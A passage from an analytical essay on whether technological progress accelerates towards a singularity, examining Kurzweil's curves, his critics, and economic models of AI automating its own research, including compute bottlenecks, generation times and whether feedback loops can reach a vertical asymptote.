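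The curve also has a different shape from the one Kurzweil's theory predicts. If the gap between events is proportional to their age, then the rate of events is proportional to 1/(t₀ − t), where t₀ is the date from which age is counted. This is a hyperbola that becomes vertical at t₀. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Andrey Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil printed a graph of a hyperbola to explain mathematical singularities but didn't notice that his own milestones followed the same curve. Korotayev's fit puts the asymptote at 2029, but he interprets that date as when acceleration gives way to a slowdown. *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity* agrees that the acceleration looks hyperbolic and doesn't expect it to continue, citing population growth as a precedent.

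Elsewhere Kurzweil uses a third kind of curve, on which the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Continuous growth at that pace would give about 14,800 years, while counting each decade at its final rate gives the higher figure. The difference hardly matters, because nobody has defined a year of progress well enough to check either number.

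### The same milestones on an S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, grouped the events from these lists into the 28 "canonical milestones" that Kurzweil also uses, but he came to the opposite conclusion. As *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains, Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important and divided this importance by the time to the next milestone to measure how much complexity each one added. The running total could fit either the first half of a logistic curve or growth towards a singularity. Modis preferred the logistic curve, and in 2002 he predicted that change would soon stop accelerating.

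Modis argues that societies tend to bring runaway trends under control, sometimes without a conscious decision, and gives overpopulation and fatal car accidents as examples. Such control could slow technological progress, though it would hardly affect every technology equally.

Twenty years later, Modis compared the two forecasts in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. An exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. The logistic curve put the next one around 2033. The lack of milestones seemed to favor the logistic curve, but Modis later revised the list. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as a milestone about as important as the internet and expects the next in 2050–2052. If AI became a milestone in the early 2020s, it came at least 12 years after the exponential forecast of 2008 and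 about ten years before the logistic forecast of around 2033.

Modis (2026) now suggests that societal complexity may be at its peak. The rise and fall he describes resembles that of population growth, which would make sense if more people produce more innovations. But the conclusion depends heavily on treating AI as equal to earlier milestones. If AI is much more important than the internet, it adds more complexity by his measure, and the curve may not have reached its peak.

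### Is the singularity always near?

Kurzweil's milestone chart stopped about 30 years before the present. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, where the time to the next event shrank towards zero, making the singularity seem to be happening already. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly uses the extended chart to argue that the same graph drawn in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800.

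Kelly makes a similar point about exponentials on ordinary axes. He reproduces drawings by Philip Winston in which a curve looks almost vertical at year 30. Extending the chart by ten years makes the curve look nearly flat at year 30 and moves the steep part to year 40. An exponential therefore looks about to go vertical from any date on it, and Kelly concludes that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer.

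In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agrees that an exponential looks the same everywhere. He calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because the time axis was logarithmic. He writes that to extend a trend, one must use an ordinary time axis and make sure that suitable paradigms will be available and won't reach their limits. This concession is important because it means each successor paradigm needs its own evidence.

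He also argues that steady exponential growth can have sudden effects. The early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three doublings, and only a few thousand scientists cared. It later grew from 10 million to 80 million at the same rate, with a far greater effect on society.

Kelly is right that an exponential curve doesn't single out any date. Kurzweil gets a date by choosing a threshold, such as the computing power needed to match a human brain, and calculating when the curve will reach it. This is legitimate, but the date is only as reliable as the estimate of the threshold and the assumption that reaching it will have the expected effect.

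Kelly's argument doesn't work against every steepening curve. The earlier example, 100/(100 − t), becomes vertical at year 100 whether the observer looks from year 50 or year 90. One way to tell a real asymptote from an illusory one is to check whether its predicted date stays the same as new data come in. The exponential milestone trend that Modis tested failed a related check when the events it predicted didn't appear. An older prediction came from the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction. According to Fisher and Severini, he later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

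In a later exchange with a reader, Kelly accepted that society could go through a sudden change in kind "any day now". He objects to using an exponential curve to predict the date of such a change, which leaves open whether one will happen.

A weaker version of Kurzweil's claim still holds. A series of technologies can improve exponentially for much longer than any one of them if physics leaves room for improvement, people want more of the product, and investment keeps growing. Computing has done so for more than 80 years, which is a good reason to expect further progress there. But nobody has shown that a new technology will always take over when an old one levels off, or that technology in general improves the way computing has.

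### Nordmann's grandmother

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann (2008) denies that technological change has sped up at all. He compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent during her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, watched people walk on the Moon, but little came of it. Apart from that, he mainly saw the development of information technology, along with the contraceptive pill.

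Kurzweil's supporters could reply with charts of economic growth, which turn sharply upwards around 1750. Nordmann thinks these mostly show the spread of capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour. He is right that output can grow without new technology, but two and a half centuries of rising productivity would be hard to explain without engines, electricity and modern agriculture.

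His comparison is strongest for household technology and child mortality. Once child mortality has fallen by 80 per cent, no later fall can be as large in absolute terms, because the rate can't drop below zero. The comparison is weaker where he argues that deaths from cancer and stroke had continued practically unabated. In the United States, the age-adjusted death rate from stroke fell by about three-quarters between 1960 and 2008.

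Nordmann also mocks an extrapolation about devices that read signals from the brain. People could transmit 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 bits, about five letters, in 2006, so enthusiasts expected the devices to match the speed of speech by 2020. They were too optimistic, but less foolish than he suggested. In 2023, teams at Stanford and in San Francisco reported brain implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, around half the speed of ordinary conversation. As he had warned, faster transmission was not enough, and researchers also had to learn how brain activity corresponds to speech.

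His denial is a useful check on claims about technology in general because he judges inventions by their effect on people's lives. It isn't evidence against acceleration within computing, where engineers can measure performance directly.

### What each doubling costs

The best statistical evidence for such acceleration is a study by Béla Nagy and colleagues (2011), *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They examined six series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject constant exponential growth but not growth with shrinking doubling times. The study supports Kurzweil's claim that the growth rate has risen over the long run, without relying on his list of milestones.

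But a series can bend upwards because its growth rate changed once. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronic computers began to replace mechanical calculators. A long period of slow growth followed by a long period of fast growth isn't exponential overall, even if growth is steady within each period. One such change gives little reason to expect another acceleration, just as the Industrial Revolution alone would not show that economic growth must speed up again.

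Later work by Nagy's group points to steadier growth. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) tested forecasting rules on 62 technologies, from chemicals to electronics. The best was Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. Assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year worked almost as well, because production usually grew exponentially. This suggests that progress could slow if production stops growing exponentially.

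Research effort has also increased. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) compares progress with the effective number of researchers, calculated as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady rate of about 35 per cent a year, but sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Nordmann had made the same point in general terms, noting that chipmakers adopted Moore's law as a road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it.

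Kurzweil's first model includes the growing investment he expects, but it makes the growth rate proportional to the resources used. If research effort stands for those resources, an 18-fold increase should have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks. Instead, the doubling time stayed roughly the same, because each further improvement had become harder to find and the additional researchers only made up for that.

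For this reason, the steady growth of Moore's law is weak evidence for acceleration. Engineers achieved it while their numbers kept rising. Jones's equation, with values that match these figures, implies that the growth rate would have halved in about 15 years if the effective number of researchers had stopped growing. Steady exponential growth can look self-sustaining even when it takes more effort every year.

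Some later research disputes the broader claim that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) followed American firms over 45 years and found that researchers had become more productive at obtaining patents, while the firms' growth had slowed for reasons unrelated to patenting. This matters for the economy as a whole, where growth is an indirect measure of ideas, but it is less relevant to chips, where Bloom and his co-authors compared research effort with the number of transistors.

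The return on that effort was still high. Each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings in the number of transistors on a chip. But effort had to grow by almost 7 per cent a year, and human researchers alone can't keep that up for ever, because a century of such growth would multiply their number by about 900.

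## Could AI that does AI research make progress feed on itself?

AI systems might take over the work of human researchers. Each improvement in AI would then add to the supply of researchers, who would improve AI further. This would restore the feedback loop that broke when rising wealth stopped leading people to have more children. Many writers now base the case for a transition on this mechanism and treat the historical curves as background. The mechanism has an advantage over the curves because researchers can work out what it requires and try to measure it.

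The statistician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965, in a passage that Ord quotes. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's argument shows that there would be a loop, but not how much each round would improve the machines. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the successor designs one that is 5 per cent better again, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines would keep improving for ever, but would never be more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

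### Infinitely many doublings in four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modeled this feedback loop mathematically in 1985. Ord credits him with an early version of today's standard model, in which AIs that do research speed up Moore's law and so speed themselves up.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on making computers faster, and they need two years to double computer speed. They then run on computers twice as fast, so they do the same amount of work in half the time, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. The first ten, which make computers about a thousand times as fast, are finished a day or two before the four years are up.

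The example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If later doublings take more, the result can change completely.

| Research needed for each doubling | Length of the first four doublings (years) | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | No limit |
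| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | No limit |

In the second row, progress gets harder but still explodes, only later. In the third, the extra speed exactly makes up for the extra difficulty, and growth is exponential. In the last, AI still improves AI, but progress slows down. Both sides therefore have to compare the two effects, because a sceptic can't settle the question just by showing that ideas are getting harder to find, nor can a believer by showing that AI improves AI.

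### The standard model

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use an equation very similar to the one Charles Jones introduced for the economy to make the comparison. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper focuses on software because a company can use better software for research almost immediately, while better chips take years to design and manufacture.

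Let A be the quality of AI software and E the effective amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ.

As before, λ measures how strongly progress responds to more effort, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. With human researchers, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all the research, it depends on A. If A measures how efficiently software uses chips, then doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has. So E = kA, where k is a constant, and

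dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ.

Dividing this by A gives the growth rate of A, cA^(λ−β), which rises as software improves if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which must be above 1. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls.

Researchers can estimate this ratio, r, from past data, because technology grows r times as fast as research effort when both grow steadily. A high r produces an explosion only if the technology itself supplies the research effort. For the number of transistors on a chip, r was about 5, but Moore's law didn't lead to an explosion because chips didn't do the engineers' work.

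Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as central values, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast training has become more efficient. The next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings and about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks. If nothing else intervened, infinitely many doublings would be complete after 19 months. In the paper's supplement, they treat that infinity as a point where the equation breaks down.

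Real progress comes in separate discoveries at irregular times. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a run of bad luck could stop the loop by replacing the smooth curve with random improvements that arrive more often as software gets better. The threshold stays the same in this model, and an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise.

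Luck does affect the date. With the same central values, and improvements of 1 per cent each, the explosion comes after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90 per cent of cases. If each discovery doubles the quality of the software, the range widens to between 10 and 32 months. Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. Still, this is about as close as the subject comes to a proof that a transition is inevitable and only its date is uncertain, though it assumes that r is constant, above 1 and the only thing that matters.

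### Is r above 1?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this criterion in 2025 and concluded that AI software plausibly meets it. The central values that Chan and colleagues use come from later work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. For each field, they compared the growth in software efficiency with the growth in research effort, which they estimated from publications.

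Their three central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. The 90 per cent ranges are much less conclusive. For language models, the range is 1.07 to 3.21. For the other two fields, the ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, which allow for either a strong explosion or a loop that fades.

The ranges are wide because r is one growth rate divided by another, and nobody has measured either well. For example, research effort can be measured at one company instead of across the field. After late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing grew roughly 3.7-fold a year and its staff roughly 2.3-fold. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. By one common estimate, training efficiency improved threefold a year over a similar period, which gives an r of 0.95. If efficiency instead doubled every 4.5 months,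 as the 17-month calculation assumes, r would be 1.6. Two reasonable estimates of efficiency growth therefore put r on opposite sides of the threshold.

Counting papers has its own problems. Language models draw heavily on research in other fields, including computer vision, so a count limited to one field leaves out some of the effort behind its progress. A broader count includes a lot of work that contributed nothing. The resulting error could make the estimate of r too high or too low, depending on which group of researchers grew faster.

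A more worrying problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some software improvements help much only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly outperforms older designs in large training runs but has only a small advantage in small ones. Some of the historical gains attributed to researchers may therefore have depended on more chips, and r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, and including them would raise r.

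The average λ of 1.40 suggests that something of this kind has happened, since λ is at most 1 in Jones's equation. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The estimate of r could still be right, because we can estimate r, the ratio of λ to β, from steady growth much better than we can estimate either λ or β. If we keep r at 1.39 but lower λ to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

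Automation would still matter if r were below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the daily work of at least two million researchers, provided that expert AI costs no more to run than today's systems. Frontier companies employ thousands. Suppose this workforce made progress ten times as fast at first, but λ − β was −0.3, so each doubling of software efficiency took 23 per cent longer than the last. Progress would return to its old pace after about 11 doublings, when software would be some 2,000 times as efficient. Those doublings would take a year and a half, compared with four years at the old pace. A big enough burst of progress might count as a singularity-like transition, even without sustained acceleration.

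### When experiments need computing power

The standard model counts labour as the only input to research, but AI research also involves experiments that use large amounts of computing power. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other when σ is above 1 (the inputs are substitutes), but the scarcer input sets a limit when σ is below 1 (they are complements). Suppose σ is 0.5, and labour and computing power start at one unit each and matter equally. Doubling labour alone then raises total effort by a third, and even infinite labour only doubles it.

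*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what an explosion requires in each case when the stock of chips is fixed. In the table, γ is the weight of computing power in research.

| Labour and computing power | What extra labour achieves | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ > 1) | It can replace experiments | λ > β |
| Borderline (σ = 1) | It helps, but less than before | (1 − γ)λ > β |
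| Complements (σ < 1) | It helps up to a ceiling | β < 0 |

The first condition is familiar. The last requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If that were true, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, and hardly anyone believes they could.

The borderline case is also demanding, because with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, γ would have to be below 0.28. OpenAI reportedly spent about $1 billion on computing for research in 2024 and $700 million on salaries. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, γ is about 0.6, and the effective r drops from 1.39 to about 0.55. A company that is short of good researchers might spend too little on them, which would make the true γ smaller, but γ would have to be less than half as large to fall below 0.28.

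To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Over this period computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the share of the companies' budgets spent on computing rose. If the two were complements, that share would have fallen, because companies would have used the savings to hire. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, well into the range where labour can replace computing power.

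They then repeated the analysis on the assumption that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, since a technique that works on a small model may fail on a big one. Training runs grew so fast that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still devoted more of their budgets to computing, as one would expect if they couldn't do without the experiments. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

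So the same 27 observations support an explosion under one assumption and rule it out under the other. There are reasons to doubt both results. If the first version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed drastically. The second version relies on very poor data. No one outside the companies knew how much computing power went to research, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of the amount used for training, for every company and every year, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. That makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

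Better data on past spending might not settle the matter, because AI could change how research works. More efficient software doesn't remove the limit by itself, since it lets a company run larger experiments but also train larger models, which the experiments then have to match. It would help more to get better at predicting how large models will perform from tests on small ones. Researchers can already forecast some aspects of a model's performance from much smaller training runs. If AI kept extending the range of these forecasts, each chip would support a growing number of useful experiments.

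Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, still considers a computing bottleneck very plausible. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, while the computing power used for training grew no faster than before. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes this as evidence against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps without extra chips. The finding doesn't count against the milder view that chips would cap progress at several times today's pace. Davidson thinks accelerating progress has become more likely but calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

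### Several loops that reinforce each other

The computing bottleneck depends on the supply of chips staying fixed or growing slowly, but AI could work on chips too. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, distinguishes three feedback loops, one each for AI's improvements to its software, to chip design and to chip production.

Two loops can explode together even if neither could do so alone. Let S be the quality of software and C the amount of computing power that a fixed budget buys. The supply of AI labour is then proportional to SC, since it grows with better software and with better chips. If both fields follow the standard equation, steady growth requires

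- growth of S = r₁ × (growth of S + growth of C),
- growth of C = r₂ × (growth of S + growth of C),

where r₁ and r₂ are the returns to research in software and in chips. Adding the two lines shows that steady growth is possible only if r₁ + r₂ = 1. If the sum is larger, growth accelerates. Software with an r of 0.7 would fade alone, but together with chip research whose r is 0.5 it would explode.

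Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, develop a much more general model with many sectors, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if this technological loop and the economic loop are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

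The two-sector example suggests why even 5 per cent could matter. If AI supplies 5 per cent of the labour in chip research, it contributes 5 per cent of that field's r to the sum. For chips, r was about 5, so the contribution is 0.25, and software would need an r of only 0.75. This is a rough guide, since the figure of 5 refers to transistors on a chip and may not carry over to the cost of computing. Factories also take years to build, so this loop is much slower than the one for software.

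Tasks that AI can't do are another possible bottleneck. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. To reach a hundred times, AI would have to take over 99 per cent. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough to keep shrinking the share left to people. There is almost no evidence about which tasks will resist automation the longest or how much they would hold back the rest. The six-year result therefore shows that modest automation outside software could be enough, but not how likely that is.

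### More copies or better minds?

Some philosophers object to the hypothesis on more general grounds. In most fields, researchers make the easiest discoveries first, and the slowest-growing input eventually limits the others. Feedback loops usually weaken for these reasons, so a prediction that one will strengthen through many doublings should come with good evidence that AI research is different. It is also unclear whether the quantity in the equations is intelligence.

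Supporters can partly answer this by pointing out that the standard model already includes the fact that ideas get harder to find, and that the outcome depends on whether β exceeds λ. The estimates of r are also an attempt to provide the evidence the critics ask for. But they come from a few years of data on three fields, and forecasters apply them to a situation unlike anything in those data. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested this kind of equation on growth of a few per cent a year. They also note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how many doublings will come before that.

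The number matters because the early part of the explosion is less dramatic than it sounds. The nine doublings in the 17-month calculation would take about 40 months at today's pace. If the acceleration continued, the next nine would take less than seven weeks. If r fell below 1 after the first nine, the world would still get an impressive jump. A change far larger than in any earlier period would probably require r to stay above 1 for many more doublings, and historical data can't show that it will.

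The doubt about intelligence is harder to answer. In the simplest version of the model, doubling A means running twice as many copies of the same system, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. A huge number of copies of a weak system might never discover what one brilliant researcher would. Chan and colleagues also consider a version in which software improvements produce more capable systems. For this they have to assume that the systems' contribution to research rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable.

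Ord thinks the simple version may still be useful as a lower bound. AI researchers could work on intelligence as well as efficiency, and they would presumably choose the mix that brought the fastest progress. Investing in more intelligent researchers might also be worth far more than investing the same amount in extra copies, which would make the loop stronger than the estimates of r suggest. But intelligence might improve much more slowly than efficiency, and there is no accepted scale for comparing them.

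A lack of data could hold back intelligence in particular. After 2028, the amount of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress, and people may have little to teach a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers address these limits by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the answers are right. This method suits AI research fairly well, because a system can change some code, run it and measure the effect. In biology, feedback is slower and more expensive.

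That difference also affects what a software explosion would do to technology in general. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI better than people in every field might not speed up technological progress much, because scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers would need specialised materials, and new products would have to satisfy regulators.

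## Can a real process reach a vertical asymptote?

Chan and colleagues don't take the infinity at the end of their 19-month calculation literally. But it matters where the model breaks down, because a feedback loop could still transform the world if its limit were distant, but might not if it slowed down early. Ord has worked out what a loop needs to reach infinity, and the requirements are stricter than the standard model suggests.

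### Adding up the time for the climb

If a quantity A grows at a speed f(A) that depends only on its current level, then gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives the date of the asymptote:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

A becomes infinite at a finite date if this integral is finite and f(A) stays above zero at every level of A. If f(A) falls to zero at some level, growth stops there.

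The table applies this test to four growth rules, with time in years and natural logarithms.

| Speed of growth | How long the climb takes | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| A | Each doubling takes 0.69 years | No limit |
| A² | From 1, doublings take 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 … | 1 year |
| A log A | Each squaring takes 0.69 years | No limit |
| A (log A)² | From 2, squarings take 0.72, 0.36, 0.18 … | 1.44 years |

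If a quantity A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, the rule Kurzweil preferred, it never reaches infinity in finite time, because each squaring of A takes equally long. If the rate is instead proportional to A (log A)², A reaches infinity in finite time, so its curve has a vertical asymptote.

In the standard family of models, where the speed is kA^p, all super-exponential growth leads to a vertical asymptote. Growth at a speed of A log A is also super-exponential but never reaches one, so the result depends on the formula and doesn't hold for feedback in general. On its own, this exception would matter little. Ord considers it narrow, because a loop that followed A log A could drop below the threshold for super-exponential growth if ideas got even slightly harder to find.

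### Progress in rounds

The more serious problem is that these equations assume every improvement feeds back immediately. In practice, an AI system has to design a successor, and someone has to train and test that successor before it can contribute to research. Progress therefore comes in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*, a term borrowed from the study of populations and nuclear chain reactions.

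Applying a growth rule in rounds instead of continuously can remove the asymptote. Under the continuous rule dA/dt = A², with time in years, a quantity that starts at 1 reaches infinity after one year. If each round instead adds A² to A once a year, the quantity is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth, more than three million. It grows extremely fast but is still finite after any number of years.

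Ord proves that a loop of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions both hold:

- the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total;
- the gains from all the rounds add up without bound.

Each round adds a finite amount, so A can become infinite only after infinitely many rounds. If the rounds have an infinite total length, only finitely many fit before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the total gain is finite, A never exceeds its starting level plus that total. If instead the total length is finite and the total gain is infinite, all the rounds end by some finite date. The accumulated gains pass any chosen level after finitely many rounds, and therefore before that date, so A exceeds every finite level by then.

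To meet the first condition, the rounds must shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. If the first round takes 24 months and the nth takes 24/n months, the lengths approach zero but their sum has no limit. The millionth round would end after about 29 years, and if capability doubled every round, it would have doubled a million times by then but still be finite. If the nth round took 24/n² months instead, all the rounds would end within about 39 months. Ord credits Hans Moravec with noticing this difference in a model of ever faster computers.

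The second condition is easy to meet. The gains can even shrink, as long as they don't shrink too fast. Gains of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on add up to infinity, and they do so in finite time if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. But if the rounds have a minimum length, the total can't reach infinity in finite time, however large each gain is.

This also limits what an observer can learn from doubling times. When A jumps from 1,806 to more than three million in one year, it doubles almost 11 times, and the next year it doubles more than 21 times. The doubling time falls towards zero, but A stays finite at every date because each round still takes a year. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

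### A loop with a one-month minimum

In Solomonoff's loop, computers double in speed after two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. The loop satisfies both conditions, and the computers' speed becomes infinite after 48 months. If no round could take less than a month, the first five rounds would still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, but every later round would take one month.

| Capability (start = 1) | Month reached without a minimum | Month reached with a one-month minimum |
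|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 128 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| About 1 million | Two minutes before month 48 | 61.5 |

The two models are identical until month 46.5. At month 48, capability is infinite in the first and 64 times its starting level in the second, which then grows exponentially, doubling every month. Someone who fitted a hyperbola to the second model's data up to month 46.5 would get an excellent fit and a firm date for an infinity that the model never reaches.

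In the year after that date, capability would still double 12 times, growing about 4,000-fold, which would have taken 24 years at the original pace. If the minimum generation time were six months, capability at month 48 would be 16 times the starting level and would then double every six months, only four times as fast as at the start. In this example, the final speed-up depends entirely on how short the generation time can get.

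Nobody knows how far that is. AI research contains loops of very different lengths. Developing the next type of machine for printing chips can take decades, and designing a better training method takes months. A system can take just seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and instructions. Ord doubts that the shortest loops could run away on their own, because a better scaffold around an unchanged model soon stops helping. The longer loops can get faster, but each probably has a minimum length.

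Training is the main bottleneck for software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could keep shortening them. This is a good reason to expect the generation time to fall, but companies have often used such efficiency gains to train a larger model in the same time instead. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, warns that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily shorten the next, and that checking each new system may become more expensive.

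### When new software takes time to deploy

Li and colleagues proved a similar result for the standard model itself. In their version, better software adds to the research workforce only after a fixed deployment time D, while the difficulty of finding the next idea depends on the newest software. The equation becomes

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) A(t − D)^λ.

If we write B for A^β, this simplifies to

dB/dt = βcB(t − D)^r, with r = λ/β.

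B now grows at a speed that depends only on its value D months earlier. During the first D months, those earlier values date from before the start and are finite, so B rises by a finite amount. During the next D months, they come from the stretch just completed, so B again rises by a finite amount. Any date is a finite number of such stretches away, so B and A are finite on every date. This holds for every r and any fixed delay, however short, and also if discoveries arrive at random.

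Growth can still be enormous. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r every period D. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. This is faster than in the example with a one-month minimum, because here each round also brings a larger percentage gain than the one before.

The proof assumes that all the extra research labour arrives after a delay. Li and colleagues note that it doesn't cover a system with a second, instantaneous feedback channel. A delay that shrank towards zero fast enough could also restore the vertical asymptote, as in Ord's theorem. But both exceptions require the time taken by some part of the loop to be zero or approach zero, which is hard to imagine in a process that involves running experiments.

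An asymptote's date is therefore best read as a rough estimate of when growth would become very fast if the delays were short. This applies to the 19 months and to the simulation by Davidson and colleagues that produces a singularity within six years.

### An infinity that depends on the measure

A measure of a real process can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinite after ten, so it follows a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote. Over the same period, the system's success rate rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent. The infinity means only that the system has stopped making mistakes.

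Ord uses this contrast, with time between failures on one side and percentage correct on the other, to distinguish infinities in the world from infinities in how people measure it. Physicists make the same distinction. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary that nothing inside can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates, while the one at the black hole's centre remained in any coordinates.

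Switching from a measure to a percentage can remove a vertical asymptote, because a percentage has a maximum, but taking the measure's logarithm can't. Similarly, a benchmark scored out of 100 has to flatten near the top, even if the ability it measures is improving faster than ever.

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, which is the length of tasks a system completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. If a system has a constant risk of a fatal mistake per hour of work, its time horizon in hours is 0.69 divided by that risk. Halving the risk doubles the horizon, and removing it makes the horizon infinite.

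A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were. It would be very useful, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Other systems might solve much harder problems with less computing power. A time-horizon curve that goes vertical in a particular year therefore does not forecast a singularity in that year. Long horizons would not necessarily shorten the rounds of AI research either, since they measure how long a task a system can handle, not how quickly it works.

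Computing efficiency has a related weakness. Even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce a system that excels at tasks where there is no clean way to check an answer. Efficiency could then rise towards infinity while a broader measure of intelligence levelled off.

### How much room is left?

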